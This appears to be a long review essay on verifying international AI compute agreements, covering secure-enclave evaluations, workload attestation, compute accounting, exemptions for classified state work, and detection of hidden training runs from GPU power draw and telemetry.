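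The UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried this with Anthropic in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot, which the non-profit OpenMined ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. A researcher wrote the test using mock data. The institute and Anthropic then reviewed and signed the code and released their files to the protected machine, which returned the result and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the files, running the test and delivering the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

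The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of one of Anthropic's own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. It showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out. Neither side risked a real secret, so the pilot did not test whether the hardware would protect one. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. The team warned that on a larger cluster, the timing of communication between GPUs might leak more information.

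Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that outside evaluators had tested one of its Gemini models on confidential questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Google DeepMind could not see their prompts or the model's responses. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues report that the tests with the MLCommons benchmark ran on H100s in Google's cloud. This was a harder case than the 2024 pilot because the evaluators had to hide their questions from a company that both owned the model and operated the machines. They still had to trust Google not to attack the hardware physically.

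A signed result describes only the model that the developer supplied. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a verifier must also confirm that the tested code and weights match those used in training or deployment. Otherwise, a developer could submit a harmless model and deploy a different one.

The usual start-up check is not enough to prove how a model was trained, so Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates. When a job starts, the tenant declares whether it is training or inference and where its weights and data are in memory. Trusted system software checks the declaration while the job runs, and the chips sign a certificate that links the finished model to its code and data. A limited version exists as open-source software. Checking the declaration is still an unsolved problem when the tenant may have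 disguised its weights or data. The certificates also depend on the signing keys staying secret, and researchers have already used stolen keys to forge attestation reports.

A verifier can check a job without depending on the tenant's chips by re-running part of it. The tenant saves its code, data and intermediate versions of the weights. The verifier then repeats random segments of the run on a separate cluster and compares the results. Baker and colleagues trace this idea partly to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit on monitoring compute to verify rules on large training runs, and later proposals build on several of the paper's ideas. The verifier needs to know that nobody has tampered with the separate cluster, and the tenant needs to control what information leaves it. Matching results are not conclusive, because a tenant might construct a record that passes the test without having done the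 declared training. Researchers have designed further tests to detect this, but it is unclear which ones are sufficient.

### Proof that nothing else ran

Attestation and re-running can support the claim that a declared workload ran, but neither can show by itself that the same GPUs ran nothing else during the same month. A GPU that produces no certificate may be idle, broken or running a covert workload.

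Baker and colleagues separate four claims that a verifier has to check:

- The declared jobs ran as described.
- Those jobs followed the rules.
- The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
- There are no large hidden clusters.

A cheater will look for the weakest of the four, so even excellent attestation of declared jobs adds little if nobody has counted the chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) similarly distinguishes correctness (whether known chips do what their owners declared) from completeness (whether the verifier knows about all the chips that could train a model).

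Compute accounting uses evidence about individual jobs to check claims about the whole cluster. Suppose inspectors have confirmed that a cluster contains 10,000 GPUs, which provide 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can match 7 million of those hours to jobs it has checked, at most 200,000 could have been used for hidden work. Tenants can't discard a job's certificate unnoticed, because its hours would then be unaccounted for.

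The weak point is estimating how many GPU-hours a declared job needed. Suppose a tenant declares that a training run took all 7.2 million GPU-hours at 40% of the chips' peak speed. If its software reached 50%, the run would have needed only 5.76 million, leaving 1.44 million for other work. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume high utilisation, but then an honest tenant with inefficient software would seem to be hiding something. They suggest helping such tenants improve their software, perhaps with compensation. Confidential mode also makes the estimate harder, because it slows some jobs much more than others.

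Physical measurements can narrow this gap. The verifier could estimate a chip's total operations from its power draw, or check hour by hour whether the power pattern fits the declared job. Alternatively, trusted software on the chip could keep a secure count of its certificates, so the verifier could detect a missing one without estimating efficiency.

Cankaya and colleagues propose collecting evidence at the edge of the cluster instead. Their device fingerprints traffic between the cluster and the outside world, so it does not need a trusted processor in every server. Someone still has to compare the fingerprints with the declared jobs, and the device does not address hidden clusters.

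Sharing a cluster makes it harder to account for how compute is used. The operator can report how many GPUs each customer rented, but only the tenants can explain what a confidential job did. If a tenant refuses to explain, the verifier can't distinguish its GPU hours from a covert run. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to report suspected violations, so that a failure to report would be evidence of complicity. That evidence is weaker in confidential mode, because an honest operator may have been unable to detect the violation.

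### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible checks into six layers, each meant to cover all four claims largely independently of the others. They developed the scheme from published research and 18 expert interviews and did not test it on a working cluster. Strong isolation affects the layers differently.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Likely effect of confidential computing |
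|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of code, models and data | Helps, since it supplies part of the technology |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Hinders, unless the tenant shares its keys |
| Physical sensors | Power draw and similar measurements, combined with re-running | Small, since the sensors sit outside the chip |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | The operator's staff know less; the tenant's know as much as before |
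| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | The same |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals, hacked systems | Makes hacking harder |

The first two layers conflict on a cluster that uses confidential mode for everyday work. A network tap captures only encrypted traffic, so the tenant must either give the keys to a machine that both sides trust or leave the traffic unencrypted. Baker and colleagues suggest using confidential mode only for occasional tests on a small part of the hardware. This might suit a company that owns its cluster, but a ministry renting one would lose its protection from the operator. In practice, a shared confidential cluster may therefore have fewer than six layers.

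The three personnel-based layers are the closest to ready. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper named 287 contributors, and Meta's Llama 3 paper named 529. But a state can choose loyal staff for a secret project, watch them closely and tell each one little. Classified programmes already do much of this for legitimate reasons, so whistleblowers and interviews would probably work worst on the workloads that states most want to exempt.

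Baker and colleagues expect that determined states can get around the technical layers until research has progressed substantially. They doubt that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips will be robust enough, and fixing a flaw in the silicon could mean replacing millions of chips. They calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors are easier to replace, but they provide only indirect evidence of what a chip is doing, with a larger margin of error.

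Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Showing that known chips are not training a large model is harder, and one of the most promising ideas is to limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of 128 GPUs, for example, could keep its fast internal links but have a very slow connection to everything else. It could still receive prompts and send answers, but could not efficiently exchange the updates that a large distributed training run needs.

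This method suits confidential jobs unusually well, because the verifier checks the cables and network equipment without access to the code. A group of 128 GPUs could still train a model by itself, though slowly. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each GPU, the group would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations. Training methods that need less communication would weaken the limit, because several groups could then work on the same model.

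### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. It finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, including cryptographic proof of how a model was trained and on-chip counters that measure computation. It cites an estimate that developing on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years.

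The easiest on-chip meter to build would reuse the H100's existing performance counters, some of which count arithmetic operations. Those counters are off in confidential mode, so NVIDIA would have to build a protected way to report a total. A monthly total would probably reveal very little about the model, but a reading every millisecond could be a serious side channel.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that encryption between chips could have a second use, proving which chips took part in a run. This would help a verifier check the declared size of a job. The paper, based on a workshop of hardware, machine-learning and policy researchers, leaves open two major problems, which are how to make the hardware resist tampering by states and how to keep its reports from exposing a company's trade secrets.

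*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) applies the same scale to inference. Fifteen of the 20 mechanisms build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, which makes inference look much easier to govern than training. But none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings depend partly on judgement, and a second person who independently rated seven of the mechanisms agreed with Ansari on five. The finding about states still seems reliable because it fits the record of attacks by people who control the machine.

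### A cluster with a classified fifth

Even perfect accounting fails if the verifier has agreed not to inspect some compute hours. States will probably ask for such exemptions for intelligence and weapons work, and some already run classified jobs on commercially operated infrastructure.

If the same 10,000-GPU cluster reserves 20% of its time for exempt work, that work gets 1.44 million GPU-hours in 30 days, or about 5.2 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. At an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per GPU (40% of a peak of 10^15), the exempt work could use about 2 × 10^24 operations a month and reach 10^25 in about five months. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

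| Exempt capacity | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 GPUs | 8 × 10^23 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2,000 GPUs (20% of 10,000) | 2 × 10^24 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 10,000 GPUs | 10^25 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 20,000 GPUs (20% of 100,000) | 2 × 10^25 | 2 weeks | 5 months |

These figures assume that the exempt GPUs spend all their time on one well-run training job. A ministry that mostly runs a chatbot or analyses documents would have much lower figures. But the verifier cannot see how the GPUs are being used, so it has to plan for the worst case.

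A percentage is therefore a poor way to write an exemption. An exempt 20% of a medium-sized cluster takes five months to reach the European threshold, while the same share of a 100,000-GPU cluster takes two weeks. Exemptions also add up across clusters. The exempt fifths of five 10,000-GPU clusters could together perform 10^25 operations in a month, although a single run across all of them would be less efficient.

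### Options for exempt state work

Some classified work may not need an exemption. A weapons laboratory could run physics simulations on ordinary CPUs, which an agreement on AI chips might not cover. Baker and colleagues list this as one way to handle non-AI work on AI clusters. Programs written for GPUs would run more slowly, but the verifier would not have to inspect a secret simulation to confirm that it isn't a language model.

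For work that does need AI chips, a state could use **separate clusters**. The accounts for the shared cluster could then cover every hour, and inspectors there would not go near classified data. Many classified systems already require dedicated hardware, so the extra cost may be small. But the entire separate cluster would be exempt, so the verifier would need to limit its size, count its chips and ensure nobody adds more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bring AI chips together in declared facilities, partly so that inspectors can confirm they are there. A state might resist even a chip count at an intelligence site.

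Keeping the exempt cluster small limits cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that violators would want to use monitored clusters because most of the compute is there. It also warns that they could develop better algorithms in small secret facilities, and counting chips at a large cluster would not reveal this.

The state could instead stay on the shared cluster under a **capped allocation**. The operator can count GPU-hours without seeing inside a job, so a cap works with confidential mode and reveals only the quantity used. On the assumptions above, keeping exempt work below 10^25 operations a year would require a cap of about 790 GPUs, or 8% of the cluster. The cap would have to cover a state's exempt work across all cloud companies, so the companies would need to share records. It would also have to fall over time as better algorithms let developers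 train an equally capable model with less computation. If the state runs the cluster itself, the verifier can't rely on its usage records without independent sensors or inspections.

**Cleared inspectors** could examine the classified job itself, which would reveal far more than a count of hours. A domestic regulator could probably use staff who already hold the right clearance. This largely wouldn't work in a treaty between rivals, because a state will not clear its rival's officials to read secret code, and the rival has little reason to trust inspectors chosen by the other state. Both might accept officials from a third country, but those officials would still learn secrets. In nuclear arms control, the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit. Escorts can control where inspectors go, but inspectors would still remember any code they read. Inspectors who only count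 chips and check cables pose much less risk, but they cannot tell what a confidential job is doing.

The least intrusive option is **attestation limited to workload type**, in which the hardware certifies only what kind of job is running, such as inference. This could be enough for a rule that restricts only training. Baker and colleagues say that a verifier of such a rule need not check every inference job in detail if it can establish how much compute went to each purpose. However, the label has to come from software that the verifier trusts. If the state's own secret program supplies it, the certificate proves only that the program produced that label. The verifier would need an approved program that can run a classified model but cannot train one. Even then, a state with physical access to the server might forge the certificate.

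A workload label also doesn't show that the work is harmless, since inference can produce training data for another model or help design weapons. Baker and colleagues consider workload classification too coarse to fully satisfy any of their four claims.

For an agreement between rival states, separate clusters with a fixed number of chips look like the best of these options, because the verifier mainly has to count hardware and track its movement. The fixed number matters as much as the separation. A domestic regulator has less need for separation if its own cleared staff can inspect the job. Exempt inference could stay on a shared cluster if the operator ran it on groups of GPUs with slow outside connections and inspectors could check the wiring. A ministry that wanted to train a classified model would have to use the separate cluster and accept the cluster's size limit.

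## Detecting hidden training from power and telemetry

A verifier that isn't allowed to read a tenant's code can still measure the power the tenant's GPUs draw, even in confidential mode. Four studies from 2026 tested whether such measurements can reveal undeclared training. Three measured real GPUs, at most eight at a time, and the fourth simulated a whole data centre.

### Why training has a rhythm

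Because the GPUs in a training run work in step, their power draw rises and falls together. They draw more while calculating and less while exchanging results, a cycle that often repeats about once a second. *EasyRider* (2026), which describes hardware for smoothing these swings, reports that a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second, and that this happens every few seconds.

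Inference draws power less regularly than training. A language-model service adds and removes requests at every step, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect its power swings to spread over many frequencies instead of concentrating at one.

Power swings from training are detectable even on the public grid. A year of measurements by the American utility Dominion showed a load that rose and fell about every 2.5 seconds. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), the oscillation first looked like a stability problem.

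Training also uses more energy than inference for the same amount of text. A GPU has to run the model forwards, as in inference, and then backwards to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times the energy per token. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat this difference as a physical limit on how well an operator can disguise training. But an inference service that handles three times as much text could use the same energy as a training run, so the verifier would also need to know how much text the job processed.

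### Why the owner of the meter matters

NVIDIA's GPUs report their own power draw, temperature, clock speed and memory use through a standard software library. Collecting this telemetry costs almost nothing, but whoever controls the machine also controls the software that reads it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, warn that an operator could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and list what the hardware would have to guarantee: nobody can alter the readings on the chip, a signature protects them on their way to the verifier, and the monitoring program is genuine. Such protections do not exist yet, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

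A verifier can avoid the problem with its own probe, which clamps around a supply cable and measures the current directly. To change the reading, the operator has to change what the GPU does, which usually has a drawback. The operator might also try to bring in unmetered power, so Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures and inspections for hidden cables and generators. Borrowing from nuclear inspections, they also suggest that inspectors read the logs on site under the owner's supervision, and that the owner be able to examine a random sample of the devices for unauthorised functions.

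On a shared cluster, it also matters whether the tenant or the operator is hiding the training. A tenant who rents a GPU normally cannot alter what the operator's software reads, so an honest operator could use telemetry to catch a dishonest tenant. Confidential mode largely removes that option because it hides several of the readings from the host. An external probe depends on neither the tenant nor the operator. However, none of the four studies reports a test in confidential mode, which slows some kinds of work enough that it could change the power pattern.

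### Tests on real GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings once a second from nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop card to the B200. Their 1,404 runs total about 117 GPU-hours and include training, inference, scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier built from these data distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, missing 1.1% of training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of other work. It scored at least 99.4% on a GPU model left out of the examples it learned from.

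The researchers then tried 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. The classifier detected an average of 92.2% of disguised runs from families it had not been trained on. In the last round, when the evader could study the previous classifier, detection ranged from 43% to 87%. It returned to 100% once the classifier had been trained on examples of those disguises. Disguised runs spread over several GPUs were easier to detect, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of them. This is encouraging because a large training run needs many GPUs, but the biggest test used only eight.

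Rahman and Tajdari compare the last round to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Access to the classifier may be more ordinary than this comparison suggests, because a state that lets foreign inspectors install monitoring equipment would probably insist on examining the software first. The simulation by Kimpson and colleagues assumes throughout that the operator knows the detector.

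Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cable of one H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 open language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so a much slower device might be enough.

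The researchers also recorded 680 traces of disguised training. When tested on a disguise it hadn't been trained on, the classifier caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four disguises and 48 to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a GPU updates the model's weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%. The researchers designed the rule for that disguise, so it may work less well against others. In the four models for which they published slowdowns, the disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69%, so a 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days on the same number of GPUs.

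A later test suggests that this kind of classifier generalizes poorly. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two published versions of it to new recordings from an H200. One caught all the hidden training in the comparison but also classified every recording of prompt processing as training, even though prompt processing was the only kind of inference in the original data. The other made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden run entirely. A verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

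Kimpson's own monitor learned from recordings of declared work on one GPU (idle time, processing prompts and generating answers), with no examples of training. It raised an alarm when the electrical current stopped resembling those recordings. The data came to 23.4 hours, all with a small model of 168 million parameters. On the test day, the monitor found all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, although an alarm was already active when 47 of them began. The episodes lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was 3 seconds.

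The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was active for only 28 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but the test was so short that the true rate during inference could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings used to train it and set its alarm threshold. A version trained only on answer generation was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so the verifier would at least know that something was wrong. Other errors gave no such warning. When the threshold recordings included declared work that the monitor had not learned, the threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on the test day's declared work. Undeclared training in the threshold recordings had a similar effect, and a share of about 5% was enough to cut detection of one hidden run to zero.

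Kimpson therefore advises verifiers to witness the recording and to test the monitor regularly with work they know to be training. That test would expose the version that missed all 188 episodes, because it flagged only 0.17% of known training. The version with 5% training in its threshold recordings would pass because it still detected ordinary training, so the known training used in the test has to resemble what an operator might hide.

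### A simulated data centre

Kimpson and colleagues studied what a meter at the edge of a site could detect from the combined load of many GPUs. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they generated artificial power traces. The training part follows Ko and Zhu's model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), which assumes that power falls by about 30% while the GPUs exchange results. That figure is cautious compared with the 80 to 95% in *EasyRider*, since deeper swings should be easier to detect.

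A real run does not keep perfect time, since an overheated GPU or a congested link can slow every step. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted by 0.4 cycles per second. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving signal. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

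score = (total contrast along the path − total size of the jumps between frames) ÷ 36

Training scores high because its strongest frequency changes slowly. Inference produces random peaks that are usually too far apart in frequency, so the penalty for jumping between them cancels what the path gains in contrast.

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a single five-minute window. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, so standard grid telemetry, which takes readings at about that rate, would be too slow.

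Only one of the eight disguises hid a large share of the five-minute windows, and its strongest form hid 73% of them. But a training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so evidence builds up over many windows. After a day, the detector had caught 87% of the runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for the whole day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably have escaped no matter how long it watched.

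This disguise did not slow the GPUs, but the model learned less from the same amount of compute. In a test with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. Another version needed 267% more, and the detector caught every such run within six hours. If the 93% held at full scale, a run that normally takes a million GPU-hours would take 1.93 million. The added expense would matter to a company, but a state that badly wanted a secret model might accept it.

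| Study | Measurement | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise | False alarms | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Telemetry from nine GPU models | 98.9% detected | 43% detected | 3.06% of other work | Not measured |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% overall accuracy | 48–88%; at least 98% with the extra rule | No single rate comparable with the others | 28–69% slower |
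| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | All of it, with sound recordings | At least 99.9% of windows | One in 8.8 hours, mostly idle | Not measured |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter | At least 96% in five minutes | 87% within a day | 1% per window, 0.1% per day-long run | 93% more compute |

The percentages can't be ranked against each other because each team chose its own disguises. The 43% and 87% figures also come from different tasks. Rahman and Tajdari judged each short window separately, while Kimpson and colleagues had a full day to reach a verdict.

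The simulation's main weakness is its model of inference, which the researchers built themselves and have not compared with a real service. They also found that a meter detects a schedule that looks like training, whatever the GPUs are computing. They tested three further classifiers on five loads that trained no model, including a GPU's own power-management cycle and an inference service that received requests at regular intervals. Each classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces from every load as training.

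### How much hidden work a meter can rule out

Detecting a rhythm doesn't show how large a run is, which is the figure compute accounting needs. Total energy alone doesn't supply it either, because the energy per operation depends on things a power meter can't measure, such as the number format and the clock speed. In their study of covert compute, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work this uncertainty leaves room for.

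Suppose declared work fills 42% of an A100's capacity. By the researchers' measurements, each declared operation could use from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden operation as little as 0.51. If the verifier has to allow for the higher figure but the GPU uses the lower one, the difference could power hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 0.90 of the GPU's capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 0.26.

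The total is at most 1.16 at any level of declared work. It can exceed one because the researchers measure capacity in the declared number format, and hidden work might use a faster one. Real hardware may not reach this limit. In an experiment, the researchers hid work worth 0.41 of a GPU without using more energy than honest work could have used.

The limit falls to 0.34 if the verifier can re-run the declared work and knows the GPU's clock speed. No deployable method can yet provide the clock speed, and without it the limit stays at about one even if the verifier re-runs the work. The lowest figure, 0.059, also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two measured transformer set-ups.

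The paper does not extend the calculation to a whole facility. As a rough illustration, if 0.059 applied to every GPU in a cluster of 10,000, meter readings still could not rule out as much work as 590 GPUs can do at full speed. At 0.41, the figure would be 4,100 GPUs. Power measurements therefore seem much more useful for detecting training than for estimating its size.

### Several tenants behind one meter

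In the simulated data centre, one job used 90% of the computing power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. A commercial cluster may have no dominant job. Mixing jobs did not by itself prevent detection. When the main run's share fell to 20%, the detector still raised an alarm every time, although the other jobs were also forms of training and may have helped trigger it. In a separate test, unrelated work made up half the load, and the three further classifiers still detected every run.

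It is harder to tell whose training it is. If a company declares a training run on half of a cluster and a ministry declares inference on the other half, a site meter will show a training rhythm whether or not the ministry is also training. The verifier could look for a second rhythm that doesn't match the company's declared step time, but two runs can have similar rhythms, and none of the four studies tried to separate tenants this way.

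Meters that each cover less hardware would help. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard electricity meters may be enough for a whole data centre, while precise measurement of every chip could require thousands of devices and changes to the servers. A meter on each rack is a reasonable compromise when tenants rent whole racks. If two tenants share a server, or divide one GPU with MIG, the same supply feeds both, and a meter on it cannot separate their power use. Giving each tenant its own hardware therefore makes training easier to attribute and also protects tenants from one another.

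Grid operators want to eliminate the rhythmic power swings that training produces. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes connection requirements that limit how much a data centre's load may oscillate. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes reducing the swings with energy storage and small adjustments to job start times. An honest operator might install such a system and unintentionally weaken the signal that a verifier uses to detect training.

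Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting the power meter between the energy storage and the GPUs, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge as the GPUs' power draw falls and rises. This is practical if the storage serves a whole row of racks. If each rack has its own storage, the verifier has to measure much closer to the chips.

### Classified work and changing jobs

Kimpson's approach is poorly suited to classified work because it needs a recording of everything the tenant is allowed to run. If a ministry refuses to have a secret program recorded, the program sets off the alarm whenever it runs. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. The ministry could make the recording in private, but then nobody outside would know whether the recording contained training. Kimpson compares this with warhead verification, in which inspectors compare a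 weapon with a reference item and the hard part is showing that the reference is authentic.

A general classifier does not need information about the secret program. The 97% accuracy on unseen models gives some reason to think it could recognise a classified language model, provided the model resembles the open ones in the data. Physics simulations may be harder to classify because they can also repeat a regular cycle, and in the simulated data centre a non-AI program with a training-like cycle always counted as training. A weapons laboratory running such simulations could therefore trigger false alarms that it is not free to explain.

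Ordinary commercial tenants change their work constantly. Kimpson found that a reference recorded in a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. Using recordings from several sessions solved most of this for one small model, but a cloud company may serve hundreds of models and update them every few weeks. The study did not test how the number of recordings would grow in that case. Changing tenants also affect the site-level method, because its alarm threshold depends on what the facility normally looks like without training, and a cluster with new tenants every month has no stable normal state.

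### False alarms across thousands of GPUs

Even a small error rate can produce more alarms than a verifier could investigate. If 10,000 GPUs are running honest inference and a classifier wrongly flags 3.06% of its windows, about 306 GPUs would be flagged at any moment. Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours would become about 1,100 an hour across the same cluster, though that extrapolation is rough because it rests on one event and nearly all the time was idle.

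Larger meters and longer observation sharply reduce the number of false alarms. If each of the 139 racks in a 10,000-GPU cluster had a meter with the simulation's 0.1% false-alarm rate for a day-long run, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be about 13%. This assumes that false alarms on different racks are independent and that a real data centre behaves like the simulated one. Racks that run the same software may well trigger false alarms together.

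The verifier could also look for racks that move in step, since a large training run synchronises all its GPUs. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, developed a test of this kind for power companies. It measures how much of the variation at several substations comes from one common pattern. For N sites with equal swings and the same correlation ρ between each pair, the index is

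(1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

The index was tested on a simulated grid with three AI data centres, and it rises when the sites' loads move together. With three sites, it is 0.33 if their loads are independent and 0.87 if the correlation is 0.8. It might also work for racks, but these studies did not test this. Shared cooling and similar daily demand also make loads move together, so the verifier would first have to measure the index's normal level.

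Grid measurements might also hint at undeclared sites, but the size of a load is not enough to identify one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts and cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide. A synchronised rhythm in the load would be more distinctive. But power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a cluster could forbid.

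### What the meter reveals about a tenant

Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because it contains no code, data or weights. The readings do contain none of these, but other researchers have inferred a good deal from similar signals. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used a GPU's power and temperature readings to find architectural details of language and vision models, including their layers and attention heads. *Kraken* (2026) reports that electromagnetic emissions can reveal a model's parameters. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) reports recovering prompts and answers, though only from models on small devices outside data centres.

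The danger of power monitoring depends mainly on how often the verifier takes readings and how close to the chip. A probe beside one GPU that takes 10 million readings a second could be used to spy. Fitting one also requires opening the server, the same kind of access needed for attacks on the memory bus. A site meter that takes two readings a second is very unlikely to expose a prompt or a weight. It could still show when a run starts or fails, how long it lasts and how quickly it completes each step, which gives a rough clue to the model's size and set-up.

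For a state tenant, that timing can itself be secret. A rival might learn that a ministry's AI use rises during a diplomatic crisis, or that an agency has begun training just after buying new data. A meter on the ministry's own rack would show this far more clearly than a site meter, which combines the ministry's power use with every other tenant's. But combined readings also make it harder for the verifier to tell which tenant is training.

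Power companies may already have access to some of this information. Dominion could see a training-like cycle from the grid, and Chaudhary and colleagues' method would let a utility recognise synchronised training without new instruments. A slow site meter therefore adds little to what the local power company can learn. It adds more if the verifier is a foreign government without access to that company's data.

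The verifier doesn't need to keep most of what it measures. The measuring device could have a fixed low sampling rate, store its readings on site and release only a daily verdict on whether it found undeclared training. The inspected state could examine sample devices to confirm that they cannot collect or release more than this. If a device raised an alarm, however, the verifier would want to see the underlying trace, and probably the job as well.

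A ministry with confidential but unclassified work could reasonably accept these terms. An intelligence agency probably could not, because even a daily "yes" or "no" about training reveals something about its programme. It would also have strong reasons to refuse the inspection after an alarm. This adds to the case for giving intelligence work a separate cluster.
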